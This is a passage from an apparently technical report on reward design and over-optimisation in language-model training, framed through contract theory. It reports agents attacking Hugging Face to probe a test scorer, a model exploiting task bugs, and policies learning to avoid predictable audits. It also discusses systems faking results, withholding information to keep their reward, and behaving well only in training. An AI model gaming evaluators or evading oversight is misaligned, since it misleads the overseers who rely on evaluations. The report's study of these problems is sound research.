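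Gao and colleagues left out systems that deliberately manipulate their evaluator, because their models were not capable enough. By 2026, more capable models had shown this behaviour in evaluations.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' transcripts and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

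Many of the agents' tasks were unintentionally impossible, so no legitimate solution could pass. The agents also had some wrong ideas about the scorer. How a system tries to influence an evaluator can therefore depend on what the system infers about it, and a fixed table of error rates doesn't capture those inferences.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

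| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. If cheating counts as success, the score mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to get around the check. Excluding the attempts that cheated removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

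The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents, but the count covers a broader class of misbehaviour. The Hugging Face attack and the time-horizon results both come from evaluations, and neither shows which training rewards, if any, produced the behaviour.

### Stopping early and refreshing the evaluator

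Stopping training at the peak of true performance preserves the early gains. In the medical rubric run, it would have kept the score of 31.2%. But the designer can't locate the peak from the proxy score, which keeps rising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

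Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a guide based on the amount of data. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$, and a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 20%.

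A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But $p$ is hard to know in practice, and the theory assumes that labels are correct or wrong at random, so it doesn't cover an evaluator with a consistent blind spot. Stopping early also can't help much when quality falls from the start.

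Another remedy is to collect new judgements on the system's current outputs and retrain the evaluator. Gao and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. They didn't test this, but Wolf and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, later found that repeated rounds reduce over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

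A weak evaluator has to be refreshed often. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained proxies over several iterations to imitate a stronger model's judgements. A proxy that learned only the numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps every time, while one that also learned from the written feedback resisted over-optimisation better. Fresh judgements can't correct the stronger model's own mistakes.

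### Uncertainty penalties and held-out checks

A designer can train several reward models and lower an output's reward when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which such ensembles, and other forms of pessimism, reduced over-optimisation. The penalty works only if the models make different mistakes. If an answer deserves a score of 1 and five models give it 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, their disagreement triggers the penalty, but if all five give it 3, the penalty is zero even though the score is too high. Wang and colleagues cite findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so an ensemble built from one base model may miss many of the errors that matter.

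Held-out checks compare the reward with a better measure on outputs from the current policy. A validation test before training is a poor substitute. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they judge. These models do better in validation than models that don't reason first, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains on their rewards.

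Wang and colleagues also added random audits to the reward. With probability $p$, they replaced an output's proxy reward with its gold score and subtracted a fine of $F$ for each unit by which the proxy reward exceeded the gold score beyond a set tolerance. They held the expected fine $pF$ constant, which for a risk-neutral agent should make rare, severe fines as effective as frequent, mild ones. In practice, frequent audits with mild fines worked better. Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% increased the model's win rate, as judged by other models, by about 4 points, while rare audits with severe fines barely improved on no audits.

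Part of this advantage may come from the design, since auditing 20% of outputs also puts the gold score into a fifth of the rewards. Rare, large penalties also make the reward noisier, which slows learning.

Random audits were as efficient per audit as audits targeted at suspicious outputs. The targeted audits used a fixed threshold, and during training, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below it. Wang and colleagues call this a first sign that policies learn to avoid a predictable audit rule.

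## Whether a trained system responds as the theorems assume

The contract theorems assume that the agent reads a payment schedule and immediately takes the action that pays best. They also assume that payments cost the designer something, that the agent responds to a given schedule the same way every time, and that the listed outcomes cover everything the designer cares about. None of these assumptions holds for a model in training, though some of the differences help the designer.

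### Gradient steps instead of a best response

Training makes well-rewarded behaviour slightly more likely at each step. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's programs are careful, and a careful program earns $d$ more than a careless one on average, net of its cost (for example, a charge for extra tokens). Without GRPO's standardisation, training changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,d\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

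In the effort example, careful work lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 and raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.9, so with a reward of $t$ per pass, the net gain from careful work is $d = 0.6t - 0.2$. The theoretical minimum is $t = 1/3$, which makes $d$ zero. A best-responding agent breaks the tie in the designer's favour, but gradient training leaves the model unchanged. At a reward of 0.34, $d$ is only 0.004. At 0.5 it is 0.1, and the model changes 25 times as fast. When training a model, the designer should therefore set the reward well above the theoretical minimum.

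By the same equation, a model that starts out writing careful programs 1% of the time takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

If the system must respond fully in each round, each round is a whole training run. At the worst-case rates, bringing a pass/fail schedule within 0.1 of the best would take about 1,000 runs. At the 1,410 steps per run used in *Rate or Fate?*, that is about 1.41 million steps.

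### Training on many schedules first

The designer can avoid most of these runs by training the agent once on many schedules. In each episode, the agent sees a randomly chosen schedule and receives rewards under it, so it learns how to respond to schedules in general. The designer then stops training and tries schedules on the agent.

Sreenivas and Larson tested a small version of this in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. Their agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of its answers and chooses between a cheap, weak language model and a more expensive, stronger one. It also chooses how many tokens to spend. They fitted each model's accuracy after $x$ tokens with the curve

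$$q(x) = M\big(1 - e^{-k(x-b)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach, $k$ is how quickly it gets there, and $b$ is the number of tokens it uses before it gets anything right. If a token costs $c$, the agent's best budget for that model is $b + \frac{1}{k}\ln(\alpha M k/c)$, provided that using the model is worthwhile at all. As $\alpha$ rises, the agent spends more tokens and at some point may switch to the stronger model.

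The agent in the experiment was a bandit algorithm that chose from two models and 21 token budgets. It trained for 2,000 episodes of 16 questions each, with a random share in each episode. For questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the table compares the share at which the agent learned to switch models with the share predicted from the fitted curves.

| Weaker and stronger model | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
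|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |

The designer was a second bandit algorithm, which tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes against the frozen agent. For the two Llama models, it settled on a share close to the theoretical one.

The remaining gap could still greatly reduce the designer's profit. According to the fitted curves, the best share for the Llama pair is 0.367, exactly where the agent should switch to the stronger model. At that share, the stronger model answers about 70% of questions correctly and the designer keeps 44.6 percentage points' worth of value. But the trained agent still used the weaker model there, which answers about 47% correctly and leaves the designer with 30 points. A designer who calculated the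 share from the curves would therefore have lost a third of the expected profit. Experimenting on the agent could locate the actual switching point.

This experiment supports the idea of training on many schedules, but only for a simple learner. The agent had 42 options, the language models' weights never changed, and each setting was run with one random seed. The designer also had an automatic answer checker that the experiment treated as free and accurate. A language model trained this way would have to generalise across many schedules, and what it learned under one schedule could affect its behaviour under another.

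Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the bandit agent with three larger language models, which read the current share and a log of the last 20 decisions. All three chose the stronger model more often as the share rose. But they switched less sharply than the theory predicts and used too few tokens, and two of them chose the stronger model too often at low shares. These models were told to maximise profit, which a model won't do merely because a reward exists.

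Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive can affect behaviour only if it changes what an agent can do, receives, or believes. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success ($p = 0.62$). Changing the resources available to the models raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The second result shows the effect of more resources, but doesn't show that the models worked harder to earn them.

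### When payment is free

The designer loses nothing by giving training rewards, which removes most of the contract problem. The following argument is this report's own derivation from the basic model, not a theorem from the papers.

Suppose the designer knows the value $v_j$ of each outcome and cares only about value. The designer pays $K v_j$ for outcome $j$, where $K$ is a positive number. If the agent's best response is action $i$, then for every other action $k$,

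$$K R_i - c_i \ge K R_k - c_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i \ge R_k - \frac{c_k - c_i}{K}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the average value of action $i$ and $c_i$ is its cost. If no action costs more than $c_{\max}$, the designer gets within $c_{\max}/K$ of the highest possible value. With costs of at most 1 and $K = 10$, the shortfall is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know the agent's costs or what each action leads to, so there is no need to try different schedules to find out.

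Setting $K = 1$ gives the agent a reward equal to the full value. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value net of cost, which is best if the designer also bears the agent's costs. Larger values of $K$ are better only if the designer doesn't mind those costs. In the fitted curves for the Llama pair, the agent uses about 800 tokens and reaches 78% accuracy at $K = 1$, compared with about 1,290 tokens and 82% at $K = 10$. A developer who pays for the computing power might prefer $K = 1$.

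The difficulty is now estimating each outcome's value. If each estimate is off by at most $e$, the guarantee weakens by $2e$, because the estimate can be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one. With a fallible evaluator, the designer therefore faces a reward-learning problem, and the bound helps only if $e$ stays small for the outputs that training favours.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same idea in economic terms. When an employer cannot write a complete contract, it is sometimes best to sell the firm to the worker, who then receives all the returns. They argue that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human utility function, which the designer doesn't know how to write down.

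### Where payment still has a price

Contract theory remains useful when the agent is an outside provider that must receive money. Sreenivas and Larson show that even then, the designer could offer the full value and charge a fee in advance. If the agent can't pay it, the designer has to go back to offering a smaller share.

If checking each answer has a fixed cost, that cost doesn't change the best share in the paper's model, because the designer pays it whatever the agent does. It only determines whether the task is worth delegating. For the Llama pair, delegation stops being worthwhile once checking an answer costs more than the value of 44.6 points of accuracy.

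In training, the main limit is how far the model may move from the original. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, no output can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 20. Because the designer's influence is limited, the designer needs to decide which outputs to use it on.

### The language model as the agent

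Wang and colleagues solve this problem in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Their agent is a language model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and the designer chooses the rewards to give users the highest average utility. They prove that the best reward is $B$ for answers whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for answers below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the model's answers after training on those rewards, so a designer who knows the utilities can find it by trying values until the two match.

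In the earlier example with a slanted and a neutral answer, the rewards of 0 and 3 are this solution for $B = 3$, because the resulting average utility lies between the two answers' utilities.

Suppose a model gives a poor answer (utility 0) 60% of the time, a fair one (utility 0.6) 30% of the time and a good one (utility 1) 10% of the time. The table compares a reward proportional to utility with the threshold reward.

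| $B/\beta$ | Average utility, proportional reward | Average utility, threshold reward | Answers that receive $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Fair and good |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Good only |

When the designer has little influence, rewarding fair answers as much as good ones works best, because fair answers are easier to make common. This is the right choice when the reward is an incentive, though it would be a mistake if the reward were an estimate of quality.

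The KL penalty also makes the model respond smoothly to changes in the reward. Suppose 10% of the original model's programs are careful, and careful programs pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no separate cost of effort, raising the reward per pass from 0.33 to 0.34 raises the share of careful programs from 44.6% to 46.1%. The same increase would move the agent in the contract model from never making an effort to always making one. Such jumps cause much of the difficulty of learning a schedule, so a KL-regularised model should be easier to learn about than the worst-case bounds suggest.

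In their experiments, Wang and colleagues estimated each prompt's threshold from ten sampled answers. They smoothed the reward because a hard threshold made it too sensitive to small changes. They tested the smoothed reward with Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on two prompt collections, HH-RLHF and SHP. These are the average rewards when a method called ARGS used the rewards to steer the models' choice of words.

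| Model and prompts | Original model | Unshaped reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

The reward models that produced all of these scores also supplied the signal for steering, so a separate judge is a useful check. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as better than or equal to the unshaped ones in 66.8% of comparisons on average. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would each score about 67% if a third of comparisons were ties.

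The experiments changed how the models chose words without changing their weights. They therefore show that the shaped reward can work when an algorithm approximates the assumed response, but not that training produces that response. Wang and colleagues suggest using the method with GRPO, but ordinary GRPO would cancel the size of $B$ when the reward has only two values. The threshold would still affect training, but the cap would not.

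### Agents that learn from earlier rounds

The theorems also assume that an agent responds only to the current schedule. But a learning agent carries over what it learned under earlier schedules, and a designer can exploit this.

In the example, idling, moderate effort and high effort cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and are worth 0, 4 and 6 to the designer on average. Suppose the agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned it so far and takes the action with the highest total. The designer pays the agent half the value for 100 rounds. Moderate and high effort would each earn the agent 1 per round after costs. If the agent breaks the tie in the designer's favour, it chooses high effort and the designer keeps 3 per round.

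The designer then stops paying. The total for high effort falls by 2 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 1, so the agent switches to moderate effort. That total takes about 100 rounds to fall to zero, during which the designer receives 4 per round without paying anything. Over all 200 rounds, the designer averages 3.5 per round, compared with 3 under the best fixed share. The agent ends with a total of zero, the same as if it had idled throughout, so by the usual definition it has no regret.

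*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), by Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, proves that when outcomes are success or failure, the best plan against such a learner is to give it a share at first and then nothing. The designer needs to know roughly when the relationship will end, because the agent eventually stops working.

Whether the trick works depends on how the agent learns. In the example, the agent would have gained 100 by idling in every round where it chose moderate effort. An agent that learns to avoid this kind of loss, called swap regret, starts idling soon after the payments stop. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) proves that a designer can gain very little from exploiting agents with low swap regret.

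The greater danger for a developer is probably drawing the wrong conclusion. A designer who tested a zero share in rounds 101 to 200 would record a profit of 4 per round and rank the zero share above every other, although its long-run profit is zero. Discounting old observations doesn't fix this, because the misleading observations are the newest ones. The designer would have to reset the agent between schedules or wait for the old schedule's effect to wear off.

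A trained model can keep its learned behaviour for much longer than the agent in the example. If all rewards are zero, GRPO updates the model only through other terms, such as the KL penalty. Ordinary deployment resembles the second phase of the designer's plan, since the developer stops giving rewards and freezes the weights, and the model keeps behaving as it learned to.

### Tasks with several steps

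Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that plans ahead over several steps. After each step, the designer pays the agent according to the resulting situation. The agent may accept a low payment now to reach a situation where it will earn more later.

Wu and colleagues' planning method starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it finds the cheapest payment schedule for each situation, taking the later payments as given. They state that this finds the best policy for a designer who commits to all payments at the start, but a small example suggests that it doesn't always.

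Suppose a coding agent first looks for a fault and then writes a repair. At each step, effort costs 0.2 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, and each success is worth 1. The agent can succeed at the second step by writing a workaround even if it didn't find the fault. Under the backward method, the designer pays 1/3 for each success and earns 0.6 per step, or 1.2 in total.

The designer can do better by offering the second payment only if the agent found the fault. An agent that fails the first step then makes no further effort, which lowers the designer's average profit by 0.03. But the second step is worth 0.1 to the agent after its costs, so the chance to reach it helps motivate the first. The designer can therefore cut the first payment from 0.333 to 0.233, which saves 0.09 and raises total profit to 1.26. The backward method does not find this scheme because withholding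 the second payment helps only as a threat made in advance. Once the first step has failed, the designer would do better to offer the payment.

Wu and colleagues also study a designer who has to learn the schedule. Regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the designer knows the agent's costs, and of order $T^{2/3}$ for one-step tasks with unknown costs. These rates are better than the general rate for unrestricted schedules partly because the designer sees the agent's action after each step, even though the payment can't depend on it. The assumption that the designer sees the action fits a language model fairly well, since a developer can read its output. The theory also assumes that each action makes some set of outcomes more likely, by at least $\lambda$, than any other action does.

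Long tasks are still a problem. The regret bound for the faster version of the algorithm contains a factor of $1/\lambda^{H-1}$ for a task with $H$ steps, which is about 524,000 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $H = 20$. The other version avoids this factor but is slow to compute. In both versions, the agent already understands its environment and responds perfectly in every episode. Wu and colleagues leave agents that improve over time to future work.

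### A wrong model of the environment

An agent may also misjudge the effects of its actions. In the one-step effort example, suppose the agent thinks effort succeeds 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. It then requires a payment of $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ instead of 1/3. If it thinks effort always succeeds, a payment of 0.286 is enough. The average payment is then 0.257, less than the 0.30 that an agent with accurate beliefs would receive.

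Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study tasks with several steps where the agent has a wrong model of the task. In simulations where the designer knew the agent's model, the designer promised higher payments than when the two shared a model, but paid less and did better. The designer can gain by promising money for outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are.

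Promising a reward that rarely arrives probably wouldn't work for long on a system trained by reinforcement learning, because the training algorithm responds to rewards the system has received. The promise could still affect a model that reads a description of the reward schedule and plans accordingly.

Yılmaz and colleagues also had the designer infer the agent's model from its actions. The designer began with 300 candidate models and updated their probabilities over 200 episodes, in an environment with five situations and three actions. When the candidates included the agent's true model and episodes had three steps, the designer identified that model. With one step per episode, some runs settled on a wrong model because the agent rarely visited some situations. When the true model wasn't among the candidates, the designer's estimate didn't converge.

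Even small errors in the estimated model could cause a large loss. The study gives no theoretical guarantee. It also assumes the designer knows how the environment works, what each action costs the agent, and which actions the agent took. The agent's model is wrong but fixed, so the results don't cover a system whose understanding improves during training.

### Outcomes that the schedule leaves out

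The theorems assume that a fixed list of outcome categories contains everything that matters to the designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it is routinely impossible to make either contracts or reward functions this complete. Designers can't foresee every circumstance, some things would take too much work to specify, and others are impossible to measure or to teach with known methods.

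Their example is a robot that receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but later a vase stands in the robot's path. The reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks, so the robot knocks it over. Learning the reward schedule more accurately wouldn't help. Regret compares the designer's schedule with the best one that uses the same categories, and all of these schedules give the same reward for a trip whether or not the vase breaks. The designer can therefore have zero regret even though the robot breaks the vase.

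The designer could add a category for broken vases once the problem appears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with contracts that the parties plan to renegotiate when they know more. This approach works as long as the first failure is tolerable and the system accepts the new reward. They warn that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information to preserve its original reward, and that the design of the first reward affects how hard it is to change later.

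They think a better answer lies in how people fill gaps in contracts. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and social norms all add terms that the contract doesn't state. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because a broken vase may not matter if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

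A language model that judges outputs by general instructions might supply some of these missing terms, because it can penalize damage that nobody listed. But it still makes errors, and the system in training can learn what the model misses.

### Agents more capable than the designer

Principal-agent models usually assume the designer has a good description of what the agent can do, but a highly capable agent may have options the designer hasn't imagined. A model can include such options, but its conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions made about them.

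The effort example shows how fragile these conclusions can be. Suppose the agent can also fake a result that always passes, while honest effort passes 90% of the time. If honest effort costs $c$ and faking costs $d$, the agent prefers honest effort at a payment of $t$ only if

$$0.9t - c \ge t - d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \ge c + 0.1t.$$

If honest effort costs $c = 0.2$ and faking costs $d = 0.3$, a payment of 0.34 produces honest work. If a more capable agent finds both options half as costly, a payment of 0.17 is enough and the designer is better off. But if the cost of faking falls to a third while the cost of honest effort falls by half, both options cost 0.1, and no positive payment makes the agent prefer honest work. Greater capability can therefore help or harm the designer, depending on which cost falls faster, and the model doesn't predict which will.

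An economist could reply that all theories depend on their assumptions, and that simple models are often useful even when their conclusions follow directly from those assumptions. Here, the inequality at least shows that a developer should measure how hard it is for the system to fool the evaluator compared with doing the work. Carroll's guarantee for linear schedules also covers unknown actions, but not actions that severely harm the designer.

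Contracts also need enforcement, and a very capable agent might be able to prevent it. This is less of a problem during training, because the training software applies the reward automatically and the system can't refuse an update. This protection fails if the system can interfere with the software or the evaluator, or if it behaves well only while being trained.
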